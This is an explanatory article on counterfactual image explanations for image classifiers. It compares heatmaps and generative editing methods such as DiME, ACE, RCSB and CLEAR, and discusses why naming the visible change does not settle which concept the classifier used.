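# Naming What Changed: From Pixel Differences in Counterfactual Images to Concepts That Explain a Classifier

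## Counterfactual images and the problem of naming what changed

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cat or dog, healthy or sick leaf, or retina with or without signs of disease. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. Their developers choose the examples and the training procedure but never write down the rule that separates the classes, and nobody can simply read that rule off the finished network. This makes it harder for people to oversee the results where they have to, as in medical imaging and autonomous driving (Lang and Mosseri, 2022, *Introducing StylEx*).

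One way to investigate such a network is to alter a picture slightly and see whether the output changes. A counterfactual image is a realistic altered version of an input image that the target classifier (the one whose decisions need explaining) labels differently. The two images show that something in the alteration mattered to the classifier, but they don't include a name for it. A person comparing them may find the right word, the wrong one, or several that fit equally well.

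*Explaining in Style* (2021), which introduced a method called StylEx, contains a small example of the problem. A classifier sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and the explanation for one cat photograph might be that larger pupils would lower the probability of "cat" by 10%. To give this explanation, somebody had to notice that the pupils had changed, decide to call the change "larger pupils", and have grounds for thinking that pupil size, and nothing else in the picture, changed the probability.

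### What the classifier outputs

Before it outputs a label, the network computes a raw score called the logit. With two classes, the logit z is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, and the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns it back into a probability. Google's *Logistic regression* course lists some example values: a logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, 1 gives 0.731, 2 gives 0.881 and 6 gives 0.997. The people running the classifier set a decision threshold, often 0.5, and any image with a probability above it counts as "cat".

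Suppose the cat photograph starts at a logit of 2, a probability of about 0.88, and that "10%" means ten percentage points. Enlarging the pupils then lowers the probability to about 0.78 and the logit to about 1.3. With a threshold of 0.5 the label is still "cat", so the edited picture is not yet a counterfactual image in the strict sense. Changing the label would require enlarging the pupils further or changing the ears as well. With a threshold of 0.8 the original edit would have been enough, so whether a picture counts as a counterfactual depends partly on the threshold someone chose. Researchers often use the word more loosely, for any edited picture that moves the score in the intended direction.

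Whether a researcher reports logits or probabilities also matters. A drop in the logit from 1 to 0 lowers the probability by 23 percentage points, while a drop from 6 to 5 lowers it by less than half a point. An edit can therefore look unimportant merely because the classifier's probability started very close to 1. The search procedure in *Explaining in Style* uses logits, which researchers often prefer when explaining classifiers.

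### What a heatmap shows

The most common way to explain an image classifier is a heatmap, or saliency map, which is a copy of the picture with the influential regions coloured in. Many heatmap methods work backwards through the network from output to input and estimate how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that such a map can highlight influential regions but does not reveal how the network represents or uses those pixels.

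For the cat, a good heatmap would highlight both eyes, but it would look the same whether the classifier depends on their size, colour, shape, glint or rim of fur. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods in computer vision, gives a similar example in which a heatmap of a bird does not show whether the network has learned "bird beak" or just "bright area". Heatmaps are also of little use for attributes that have no particular location, such as overall colour. Even when a heatmap marks the relevant region, it does not show in which direction to change it, such as whether to make the pupils larger or smaller.

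In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested how much this limits people in practice. They built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption written into each picture. The caption always matched the object in some versions of the dataset and was often or always wrong in others. They trained four networks on different versions and tested them on pictures without captions, which showed roughly how much each network had relied on the object and how much on the caption. They also showed heatmaps from two of the networks to 50 online workers and asked how important the object and the caption had been. The workers got the right answer from the heatmaps 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Workers who were wrong were about as likely to be very confident as workers who were right.

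This result is worse for heatmaps than it first appears, because the caption and the object occupy different parts of the picture, so the workers were being asked about location, which a heatmap should show well. However, the experiment used only two heatmap methods and an artificial dataset, and the researchers were proposing a rival technique. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies. Heatmaps helped people in some tasks, but studies that found no effect, or even worse performance, were quite common, and the choice of heatmap method made surprisingly little difference. Müller also describes the basic limit discussed above, that heatmaps show users which regions matter to the classifier but not what in those regions matters.

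### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation instead states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. The idea is old in philosophy. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) applied it to automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, with a refused loan as their example: "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." In their general definition, the system returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned a different score if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the values change as little as possible, so that the explanation describes the closest possible world in which the decision is different.

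To find that world, a computer searches for an altered input x′ that makes the following sum small:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered input, f(x′) is the classifier's output for x′, y′ is the output the person wants, and d measures the distance between x and x′. The search raises the weight λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. The choice of d matters a great deal. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes in all the variables, each divided by how much that variable normally varies, because this measure tends to leave most variables unchanged. An applicant can act on an explanation that names only income much more easily than on one that requires forty small changes at once.

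Two easily forgotten features of the definition also apply to images. First, a counterfactual explanation describes the system and need not describe the world. In the paper's example, a person believes somebody is trustworthy because they are a Capricorn. Changing the birthday would change the belief, whether or not Capricorns are trustworthy. Similarly, a cat with wide pupils is still a cat, even if the classifier's score falls. Second, a counterfactual can show that a decision depended on a feature, but it can't show that a feature was irrelevant, because it reveals only some of the things a decision depends on. For example, if the smallest change that alters a decision includes the applicant's race, the decision depended on race, but race may still matter when that change leaves it out. Likewise, an altered picture in which only the ears change does not show that the classifier ignores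 the pupils.

### The same search on pixels

The loan example works well because its variables already have names. A photograph's variables are pixel values, nearly 200,000 of them in a colour picture 256 pixels square, and none means anything alone. A search run directly on pixels typically finds a faint pattern, spread over the whole picture and invisible to a human viewer, that changes the classifier's answer from "cat" to "dog" with high confidence. Researchers had known about such altered pictures, called adversarial examples, for years and regarded them as a security problem.

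Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial change "a counterfactual by a different name". They attributed the difference between the two to badly chosen distance measures and to adversarial pictures lying slightly outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both explanations. On distance, they cite experiments in which changing a single pixel was usually enough to move a picture into another class, which is the sparsest possible change but explains nothing. On realism, they note that adversarial pictures still work after being printed and photographed with a poor camera. They argue that the mathematics is identical and only the meaning of the variables differs, since income means something to a person and the redness of one pixel does not.

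Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies to both with a thought experiment about a classifier that is always right. If someone altered a handwritten 3 until it became a 9, the classifier would correctly label it 9. This classifier therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two cannot be the same. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified rightly or wrongly. Freiesleben adds the smaller difference that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original, while an adversarial example can be further away.

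Freiesleben's definition seems right, but it does not help much with naming. If the cat's pupils are enlarged until the classifier outputs "dog", viewers still see a cat. The picture is close to the original and misclassified, so it is adversarial by his definition. Yet it explains something that invisible noise does not, because viewers can see and name what changed. Browne and Swift's distinction is more useful here, but they go too far when they conclude that explanation must wait until researchers can feed networks meaningful variables or decode their inner layers. Freiesleben offers *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) as a counterexample. The paper looks for the region of a bird photograph that, if replaced by a region from a photograph of another species, would move the classifier towards that species. In one case the region was the beak. Viewers can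 make sense of that without any decoding, though they still have to supply the word "beak" and guess whether its colour or its shape made the difference.

Researchers now usually require a counterfactual image to meet three criteria. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) lists them as validity (the prediction changes), proximity (the picture stays close to the original) and plausibility (it still looks like a real picture). The plausibility criterion rules out invisible noise and cruder tricks, such as Machine Learning for Science's example of pasting cat's ears all over a picture until the classifier outputs "cat".

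Researchers make the changes with a generator, a model that has learned what real images look like, so that the results are plausible. One main kind is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network produces images while a second learns to tell them from real ones, and both improve through this competition. The other is the diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. It can then turn pure noise into a new image step by step, or alter an existing photograph by adding noise and then removing it.

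### Three separate questions

A computer can find exactly which pixels changed by subtracting the image of the cat before the edit from the image after it. The changed pixels are two dark bands where the iris used to be, plus any others the generator happened to alter.

People can disagree about what to call the change. "Larger pupils" and "darker eyes" are both natural descriptions, and "rounder pupils" fits the same pair of pictures because a cat's pupil opens from a narrow slit towards a circle. The name may come from an expert, a fixed list of terms, or a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and can write a sentence on how the second picture differs from the first. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) uses such models because comparing the pictures by eye is tedious and subjective.

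An accurate description of what changed in an image may not name what changed the classifier's output. All three descriptions of the cat's eyes are true, but they lead to different predictions about the classifier. Dogs have round pupils, so a classifier might well respond to the pupil's roundness and not to its size. Testing this requires further edits, such as rounding the pupil without enlarging it, or darkening the iris without changing the pupil. Zablocki and colleagues include a step of this kind in their method. Their altered images come from a search on the classifier itself, but the sentences come from other models that may add errors, so a sentence can read well and still be false of the classifier.

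Naming what changed requires a concept that people can state in words and recognise in new images, but a classifier may also respond to things that are not concepts in this sense. Barez and colleagues use "concept" more broadly, to include units of information inside a network that have no natural human description.

Naming the change is useful because a pixel difference applies to only one photograph; in the next one, the same coordinates may fall on the sofa. With the phrase "pupil size", someone can measure the pupils in a thousand unedited photographs and check whether the classifier's score changes with their size. A vet with no knowledge of machine learning can object that pupils widen in dim light and in fright, and that their size doesn't indicate the species. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations that help people understand a decision, contest it, or change the next one, and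 the vet's objection is a way of contesting it. The developer can then collect more photographs of cats taken in the dark.

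## How the altered image is generated and which changes it can contain

Methods for images extend the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed for loan decisions by adding a term for plausibility. In general form, they look for an image x′ that makes this sum small:

λ₁ L(f(x′), y′) + λ₂ d(x′, x) + λ₃ R(x′)

The symbols mean the same as in the loan example, except that y′ is now the class the new image should receive. L is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of y′, which falls to zero as that probability approaches 1. The distance d compares the two images either pixel by pixel or through features another network extracts from both. R is high for images that look unreal, and the three weights λ set how much each term counts. R is hard to write as a formula, so most researchers use a generator instead and search only among the images it can produce. The visible changes therefore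 depend on both the generator and the classifier, and a viewer who names them cannot easily tell which of the two they came from.

### When one term outweighs the others

If the distance term has too much weight, the edited image stays close to the original and keeps its class. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) show this in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* with an older editing method that they adapted for comparison. When the method edited a photograph of a weasel to look like a guinea pig, the classifier gave the result a guinea pig probability of 0.86 at a distance weight of 100, but only 0.05 at a weight of 1,000. Too much weight on the classification term changes the image too much. The same method turned a dingo into a wolf, but the new image no longer resembled the original, so a viewer comparing them would have too many differences to choose from.

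If realism dominates, the generator produces a plausible picture on which the classifier has little influence. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) tested the extreme case by adding noise to photographs of faces and letting a diffusion model remove it with no guidance from the classifier. The classifier's answer still changed in 8.6% of cases. Those pictures would pass as counterfactual images, although the procedure made no attempt to change the classifier's decision.

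### Patches from a real photograph

The patch method of Goyal and colleagues does without a generator. It needs the photograph under study, I, and a second photograph, I′, that the network assigns to the other class. The first part of the network turns each photograph into a coarse grid of cells, F(I) and F(I′), and the second part computes the class from the grid. For bird photographs the grid has 7 × 7 cells, each containing 512 numbers that describe roughly one area of the picture. The method builds a mixed grid:

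(1 − a) ∘ F(I) + a ∘ P F(I′)

The list a contains 49 zeros and ones, with a one for each cell to replace. P rearranges the cells of the second photograph, so any cell can go in any position, and ∘ multiplies cell by cell. The aim is to change the class by replacing as few cells as possible. Checking every combination would take too long, so the computer tries all 49 × 49 = 2,401 single replacements, keeps the one that most raises the probability of the other class, and repeats this until the class changes. Handwritten digits needed 2.67 replacements on average. Birds needed 5.3 when the two species had similar attributes and 7.4 when the researchers paired species at random.

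All the new content comes from a real photograph, and no second model influences the choice. The change is still hard to name. The selected regions lay on the bird 97% of the time, usually near a recognisable part such as the neck or a wing, but they showed the same part in both birds only 20% of the time, so swapping one beak for another is the exception. In one failed example, the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. The pasted pictures in the paper are also only illustrations. The method makes the replacement in the grid inside the network, and the mixed grid need not correspond to any possible picture.

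### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model can produce an actual picture of the change. DiME, the method that Jeanneret and colleagues introduced in 2022, first adds a moderate amount of noise to the photograph, which erases fine detail but keeps the coarse structure. The model then removes the noise in 60 steps. In an ordinary step it predicts a mean μ for the next, slightly cleaner picture and draws that picture at random around the mean, with a spread Σ. DiME shifts the mean:

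shifted mean = μ − Σ ∇L

In this formula, L combines the classification loss and the distance from the original image. Its gradient ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest, so subtracting the gradient at each step moves the image a little towards the desired class while keeping it close to the original.

However, the classifier was trained on clean photographs, and the intermediate pictures are noisy. When the gradient was computed directly on the noisy pictures, only 19.7% of the test faces changed class. At every step, DiME therefore makes a temporary, fully denoised version of the picture, computes the gradient on that version and carries it back to the noisy picture. This raised the success rate to 97.9%, but each explanation required about 1,800 runs of the diffusion model. DiME also slightly altered things that had no obvious connection with the target, such as pendants and hands.

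Augustin and colleagues extended the approach to ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a method called DVCE. It estimates the clean picture in one step, which saves a lot of time. With ordinary classifiers, however, the process produced hardly any visible change. One classifier gave a 0.99 probability of "weevil" to an edited photograph of a ladybird that looked almost unchanged. Adversarially robust classifiers, trained to withstand small malicious changes, work better here because their gradients correspond more closely to visible features. But they are less accurate, so few people use them in practice.

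DVCE uses the gradient of a robust classifier to help explain an ordinary one. At each step, it computes the gradient v of the target classifier and the gradient w of the robust one. If the angle between them is at most 30°, it follows w. If the angle is larger, it follows the direction closest to w that is within 30° of v. Augustin and colleagues call this a projection onto a cone. Any direction less than 90° from v raises the target classifier's probability for the desired class, at least for small steps. DVCE could, for example, turn mashed potato into guacamole and leave the bowl unchanged. In one study, 20 participants judged the changes meaningful in 62% of DVCE's pictures, more than for two rival methods, but found only 35% of the pictures realistic.

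Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, object that the helper model may obscure what the target classifier contributed. At the edge of the cone, the chosen direction is 0.87 (the cosine of 30°) times v plus 0.5 times a component from the robust classifier. By this measure, the target classifier contributes more. But v alone had produced hardly any visible change, so most of what a viewer sees and names probably comes from the robust classifier. If the edited animal has a longer snout, the target classifier may have responded to the snout or to a faint pattern that appeared with it.

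### Adversarial noise behind a filter

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, put the diffusion model to a different use. Their method, ACE, runs an ordinary adversarial attack on the photograph but places a diffusion model between the photograph and the classifier. The attack looks for an x′ that minimises

L(f(D(x′)), y′) + λ d(x′, x)

where D adds a little noise to the picture and then removes it. Faint, fine-grained patterns tend not to survive this treatment, so the attack has to find changes that do, such as a different shape of the mouth.

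D also changes things unrelated to the target. When the researchers targeted smiles, it sometimes altered the hair. ACE therefore has a second stage, which marks the areas that changed most, restores everything else from the original and uses the diffusion model to blend the two. This makes the change easier to name, but it also improves the score on the usual measure of realism, the FID, which compares the statistics of edited and real pictures (lower is better). A good score may therefore mostly reflect how many original pixels remain. A later paper, *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023), reports that one version of ACE scored 3.2 on smiles with the second stage and 26.1 without it.

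The choice of distance also affects the description. Adding up the absolute pixel changes gave small, local edits, while a distance based on their squares gave broader ones. Two people explaining the same decision could report "a wrinkle between the eyebrows" and "an older face" only because they used different formulas.

A more serious difficulty is that the filter can remove changes to features the classifier relies on. Classifiers can use non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the right class but can be disturbed by changes too small for people to notice. Jeanneret and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that adversarial noise contains meaningful information. Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs partly by a faint texture that one group of cameras left in the cat photographs. ACE's filter would probably erase any edit to that texture, so the attack would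 have to change the class in some other way, perhaps through the pupils. The resulting picture would show something that can change the classifier's output, but not what usually determines it.

This is an inference from the design, and it is unclear how often it happens. The visible edits do have an effect, since at least 95% of ACE's edited faces received the desired class. On ImageNet, the success rate for turning zebras into sorrel horses and the reverse was lower, at 47% or 81% depending on the distance measure. The researchers attribute this to the many factors, including the background, that an ImageNet classifier depends on.

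### Keeping the edit in one place

Other researchers restrict where the generator may make changes. STEEX (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) uses a GAN that generates a scene from a map of labelled regions, such as road, car and sky. It keeps the map fixed and changes only the regions' appearance. OCTET, by Zemni and colleagues, uses a GAN that represents a scene as separate objects, which suits driving scenes, where the decision may depend on whether there is a car ahead. Both methods make it easier to start describing a change, because the edited region or object already has a label.

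Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, argue that every counterfactual image should confine its changes to a chosen region. In their example, an earlier method turns a jay into a bulbul by changing the bird's head and feathers, but it also changes the texture of the branch and the copyright caption, so nobody can tell which change mattered. Their method, RCSB, keeps every pixel outside the region identical to the original. Inside the region, a generator trained to fill holes in pictures adds new content, guided by the classifier. The region can come from a heatmap, from a program that outlines a named object, or from a user who marks it with a digital brush. With regions from heatmaps, RCSB changed the class in 95% to 100% of pictures for three pairs of animals, including zebras and sorrels.

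Because only one region of the picture changes, users can be certain which area is behind the new prediction, as Sobieski and colleagues conclude. But users can't always tell which change within that region was responsible, because there may be several. When Sobieski and colleagues edited the shore in a photograph that the classifier had labelled "volcano", the water turned a lighter blue, stones appeared, and the label became "seashore". Either change could have caused the new label.

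In their experiment with randomly assigned regions, the regions covered 10% to 20% of the picture and often missed the pixels that mattered most to the classifier, yet editing them still changed the class in 88% to 97% of cases. Similarly, RCSB could turn a cat into a tiger by changing only the paws or only the snout. A successful edit therefore shows that changing the region can change the classifier's answer, but not that the classifier relied on that region in the original photograph.

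Luu and colleagues use a region for a different purpose, to explain ordinary classifiers without a robust helper. Their method, ECED, takes a heatmap for the original class and marks its strongest part as editable. It then runs an attack similar to ACE's on a compressed version of the picture, but sets the gradient to zero outside the marked part. The remaining gradient still points less than 90° away from the full one, so the attack still makes progress, but more slowly. Because the attack can't spread a faint pattern over the whole picture, it has to keep changing the marked part for longer, which they say makes the changes visible. ECED changed the class in 98% to 100% of the ImageNet pictures. In one, it changed an Egyptian cat into a Persian cat by making its fur longer and fluffier.

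However, the fur may not have come from the classifier. ECED generates images with Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and gives it a text naming the desired class. Stable Diffusion has its own information about what Persian cats look like, so Luu and colleagues have removed one outside influence but introduced another. Augustin and colleagues had deliberately avoided this influence by choosing a diffusion model trained without class labels. The comparison with earlier methods is also weak, because Luu and colleagues ran DVCE on a different classifier from the one they used for their own method. They report that DVCE succeeded on 83% of the zebras and sorrels, while Sobieski and colleagues report 58%.

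### Working without gradients

The diffusion methods described so far need the classifier's gradients, which requires access to its internal workings. A hospital or company may refuse that access or offer only a service that returns predictions. TIME, the method in Jeanneret and colleagues' paper on text-to-image models, needs only the predictions. It first teaches Stable Diffusion a made-up word for the general look of the training photographs. It then sorts the photographs by the classifier's predictions and teaches the model another word for each class. To explain a decision, TIME converts the photograph into noise using the word for the predicted class, then turns the noise back into a picture using the word for the desired class.

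The classifier sorts the photographs beforehand and checks the finished picture, but it has no influence on the individual edit while it is being made. This makes it considerably harder to name what the classifier used. If most of the faces it labels "old" have grey hair and glasses, the artificial word may include both, even if the classifier does not use glasses. A viewer would then see glasses appear and might reasonably, but wrongly, include them in the explanation.

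If the check fails, TIME tries again with more noise or stronger guidance. More noise raises the success rate but makes the faces less similar to the originals. In one test, going from 25 to 35 noising steps raised the success rate from 30% to 87%, while a measure of similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.72. TIME had a 97% success rate on smiles. It did less well on age, where a face recognition program matched only 79% of the edited faces to the original person.

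Driving scenes were even harder for TIME. It changed a classifier's decision between stopping and moving forward in 82% of cases, compared with 99.9% for ACE, and it altered most of the scene. In one example, the red lights disappeared and motion blur appeared. Jeanneret and colleagues consider such images useful for finding faults in a classifier, and they may well be useful as a source of guesses. But because the two changes occurred together, we can't tell from the image which one better explains the classifier's decision.

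### Methods from 2026

The newest methods keep the classifier's gradients and control the edit more tightly. When noise is removed step by step, the model can make large changes early on, while there is a lot of noise, but cannot easily confine them. Later it can confine them but may no longer be able to make the change that the class requires. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore edits the picture repeatedly at one intermediate noise level. It stops as soon as the desired class reaches a set probability, which avoids adding changes after the decision has changed. It runs about three times as fast as MaskDiME, a recent successor to DiME that limits edits to a moving region.

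The same group returned to the conflict between generator and classifier in a second method. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, compare two directions at every step: the direction v in which the generator is moving the picture to make it realistic, and the direction u that would raise the probability of the desired class. When the two conflict, they split u into a part u∥ along the line of v, which works against the generator, and a part u⊥ at right angles to it. They then use

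û = u⊥ + (1 − β) u∥

where β rises from 0 to 1 as the conflict grows. Once the angle between u and v reaches 120°, the opposing part disappears completely. In ACE the loss of information happened inside a filter, but here it is written into the formula. The method discards part of the classifier's signal because it conflicts with realism, whether or not that part reflects something the classifier normally uses. Enough remains to change the class in 99.6% of smile edits and all age edits.

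Both methods also restrict changes to the largest connected patch of a heatmap. For a classifier that depends on a cat's pupils, this patch might cover both eyes or only one. If it covers only one, a viewer would see a cat with mismatched eyes and might name the asymmetry as the change.

Oueslati and colleagues avoid some of these problems by building the classifier into the diffusion model through a layer of concepts that are named before the image is generated. Users can switch these concepts on and off.

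### Fewer changes can hide something

The edits have become much narrower over time. The table gives results that Zeng and colleagues collected in *CLEAR* for smiles on a common set of face photographs. The second column shows the average number of facial attributes that changed, according to a separate network that recognises a fixed list of them.

| Method | Class changed | Attributes changed | Correlation difference |
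|---|---|---|---|
| STEEX | not given | 5.27 | not given |
| DiME | 97.0% | 2.63 | 1.82 |
| ACE (local edits) | 95.0% | 1.56 | 2.61 |
| TIME | 97.1% | 2.97 | 2.32 |
| RCSB | 98.9% | 1.22 | 3.22 |
| ECED (different classifier) | not given | 1.32 | 5.08 |
| CLEAR | 99.6% | 1.30 | 2.28 |

A low number in the second column can mislead, as Jeanneret and colleagues warned in 2022, even though having less to choose from seems to make naming easier. Suppose a classifier has learned to associate smiling with several other attributes that often accompany it in the training photographs. A method that reveals all of these attributes would tell the user more than one that changes only the mouth, but it would score worse.

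They proposed the correlation difference, in the last column, as a remedy. It measures how much each attribute's correlation with smiling differs between the labelled photographs and the edits, and adds up these differences. A low total means that the edits reproduce the associations in the data. But the classifier may not have learned all of those associations, and the generator can introduce them by itself. In the experiments on ACE, passing the attacked pictures through the diffusion model was enough to lower the correlation difference from 3.05 to 1.68, while the number of changed attributes stayed almost the same.

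If an edit that adds a smile to a face also reddens the cheeks, the redness may come from the classifier or from the generator's training photographs. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed red cheeks and high cheekbones in ACE's smile edits and tested both features by photographing a real person. The classifier labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks raised the predicted probability of a smile further. The demonstration was small, but it used no generator, so a generator could not have caused these results.

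## Why a visible difference does not settle which concept the classifier used

Red cheeks in a smile edit are hard to interpret because the mouth changes too. But several explanations can remain even when only one attribute of one object changes. In their GIFT paper, Zablocki and colleagues give the example of a classifier that assigns a different label after a red metal ball turns brown.

### One ball, eight rules

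The example comes from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects that vary in shape, colour and material. Suppose a scene contains a red metal ball and a grey rubber cube, and the classifier gives it label 1. In the counterfactual image the ball is brown, and the label is 0. Zablocki and colleagues list four rules that would fit. The classifier may require a red object for label 1, or a red metal object. Or it may assign label 0 whenever it detects a brown object, or a brown metal object. If shape could also matter ("red ball", "brown metal ball" and so on), there are eight possible rules, and if size could matter too, there are sixteen.

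"The red metal ball became brown" accurately describes the change under all of these rules. The word "metal" may name a property the classifier uses, or it may only help the reader find the right object.

Further edits to the first picture would separate the rules. The table shows what six of them predict.

| Rule | Ball turns blue | Ball turns to rubber | Ball becomes a cube | A brown rubber cube appears |
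|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1 needs a red object | label changes | same | same | same |
| Label 1 needs a red metal object | label changes | label changes | same | same |
| Label 1 needs a red ball | label changes | same | label changes | same |
| Label 1 needs a red metal ball | label changes | label changes | label changes | same |
| Any brown object gives label 0 | same | same | same | label changes |
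| Any brown metal object gives label 0 | same | same | same | same |

It makes sense to try blue first. If the label changes, only the four "red" rules are left, and the rubber and cube edits show which one is right. If it doesn't, the same two edits on the brown ball separate the four "brown" rules. Three edits are therefore enough to separate eight rules, and fewer would not be, because each edit has only two possible results. The rest of the scene can also rule out candidates. If a red rubber cube had been next to the ball in both pictures, the second picture would still have contained a red object, and the first rule would already have been eliminated.

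This works neatly because CLEVR has a short list of attributes and I have assumed that the classifier follows one of the rules exactly. Somebody also has to think of a rule before they can test it. Zablocki and colleagues trained classifiers to detect red metal objects and then added or removed objects. With one classifier, removing red objects affected the label, but adding red objects that were not metal did not. With another, their procedure suggested "red object" and "metal object" but not the combination. Adding or removing red objects moved the label in the expected direction in a net 43% of pictures, which might have satisfied a user who had not thought of the combination. The figure rose to 62% when the researchers tried "red metal object" by hand.

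### Where the ambiguity comes from

Editing a photograph to change one attribute often changes others too, a problem known as entanglement. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) gives an example from ACE, a method that filters an adversarial attack through a diffusion model. When ACE edited faces from "young" to "old", dark patches appeared on some women's chins. The paper attributes the patches to an association between beards and age among the men in the data, and treats them as an artefact that a better method should avoid. That may be right, but the pictures would look the same if the classifier did treat a dark chin as a sign of age, in which case the patch would be the most informative part of the edit.

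Some differences arise before the search for a counterfactual begins. OCTET, the method for driving scenes, first rebuilds the photograph with its GAN. Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *OCTET*, identify this step as the main source of scattered changes. The classifier gave about 9% of the rebuilt pictures a different decision from the original, before any edits were made. Viewers can avoid part of the problem by comparing the edited picture with the rebuilt one, as *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* does in its difference maps.

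*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends that each counterfactual image ideally change a single concept, and that users get several different counterfactuals for the same photograph. The second recommendation seems more important to me, because eight rules were still left even though only the ball's colour changed.

Subtracting one picture from the other works well for the ball, because a disc stands out against an unchanged background, but it works badly for diffuse changes. If an edit gives the whole photograph a warmer tint or makes an animal's coat slightly softer, the difference map shows a small change at nearly every pixel in the affected area. A viewer can't tell from such a map that the tint became warmer or the coat softer, and may miss a small local change.

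One visible change can also have several physical causes. A ball may look brown because of its paint or dim light, and a dark patch on a chin may be stubble or a shadow. In one driving scene, Zemni and colleagues allowed only the car in front to change. The decision became "stop" when that car was closer and its brake lights stood out more. "Distance" and "braking" are both reasonable names for this change.

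Finally, people tend to see what they expect. Sobieski and colleagues warn that widely scattered edits invite confirmation bias. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) report a related problem in *GANterfactual*. The ten participants in their pilot study often projected their own reasoning onto the AI.

### A driving classifier with a hidden bias

Zemni and colleagues tested whether people would notice a flaw in a classifier that they had no reason to expect. They trained the classifier to decide from a dashboard picture whether a car can turn right, but deliberately made it so that vehicles on the left could also lead to "can't turn right".

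The participants were 40 volunteers familiar with deep learning, randomly split into two groups of 20. Both groups studied 16 pictures with the classifier's decisions, and one group also saw a counterfactual image for each. Everyone then predicted the classifier's decisions on 12 new pictures, without any explanations. In both sets the classifier was wrong on half of the pictures, so participants could not do well just by knowing how to drive. The group that had seen counterfactuals predicted 70% of the decisions correctly, compared with 52.5% for the other group (p = 0.0028).

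The researchers also asked participants to say in their own words how the classifier behaved and whether anything about it was unexpected. They counted the bias as found if an answer contained the word "left". By this measure, 65% of the counterfactual group found it, and nobody in the other group did. GIFT, which uses language models to describe the image pairs, later found the same bias.

This is good evidence that counterfactual images help, but weaker evidence that people end up with the right concept, because participants who mentioned "left" gave quite different explanations. One wrote that the model was looking for cars on the left and should also look to the right. Another wrote that it failed to distinguish between right and left, and asked whether the researchers had mirrored the training pictures without changing the labels. The second description is closer to the truth, since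 the classifier responded to cars on both sides. The two participants would disagree about how the classifier treats a road with a car only on the right, but both count as having found the bias. Others listed the left along with yellow lines and the distance to the car in front.

The seven participants who missed the bias had also seen counterfactuals. They mostly named things a driver would care about, such as double yellow lines, a car on the right or cars that were too close. Zemni and colleagues conclude that people may not find the information even when it is in the images.

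### Cloudy lungs

Mertes and colleagues studied a diffuse change. Their classifier sorts chest X-rays into healthy lungs and lungs with pneumonia, which shows up mainly as opacity, a whitish cloudiness. They trained a GAN to translate X-rays from one class to the other, adding an extra penalty whenever the translation did not change the classifier's label. With this penalty, the classifier gave 95% of the translated test images the other label, compared with 38% for a GAN that had learned only how the two sets of X-rays differ.

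The study had 118 participants, only eight of whom reported experience in health care. Each saw one kind of explanation, either counterfactual images, LIME heatmaps or LRP heatmaps. They worked through 12 X-rays with a slider that blended the original into the explanation. Because of what happened in the pilot, the researchers asked participants for their own diagnosis before asking them to predict the AI's. Participants who saw counterfactuals predicted the AI's diagnoses about one and a half standard deviations better than those who saw either heatmap (d = 1.47 for LRP and 1.55 for LIME).

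Afterwards, participants wrote down what they thought the AI focused on when it predicted pneumonia and when it predicted healthy lungs. Two annotators gave one point for an answer related to opacity or its absence and half a point for one about contrast, so the maximum was two. The counterfactual group again did better, but by a smaller margin (d = 0.85 and 0.66). Participants with heatmaps often named places instead, such as the abdomen, the spine or the armpits.

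The smaller advantage fits the idea that describing a change is harder than using it, although the two scores are not directly comparable. The annotators also had to decide which words meant the same thing. They accepted "white color in the x-ray" and "lung shadows" as opacity, but counted "clear edges" as contrast, which received half the credit. They disagreed on 21 of the 236 answers, and a third annotator settled those.

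The scoring treats opacity as the right answer because the training pictures were labelled "lung opacity". This label makes it very likely that the classifier used opacity, but Mertes and colleagues did not test that separately, and a classifier can learn other features that happen to occur with a label. They also deliberately exaggerated the counterfactuals until the classifier assigned the new class with high confidence, which they think helped non-experts but might not suit doctors. They expect the advantage over heatmaps to be greatest for textures, so the result may not carry over to changes in the position of objects.

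### Animals with known biases

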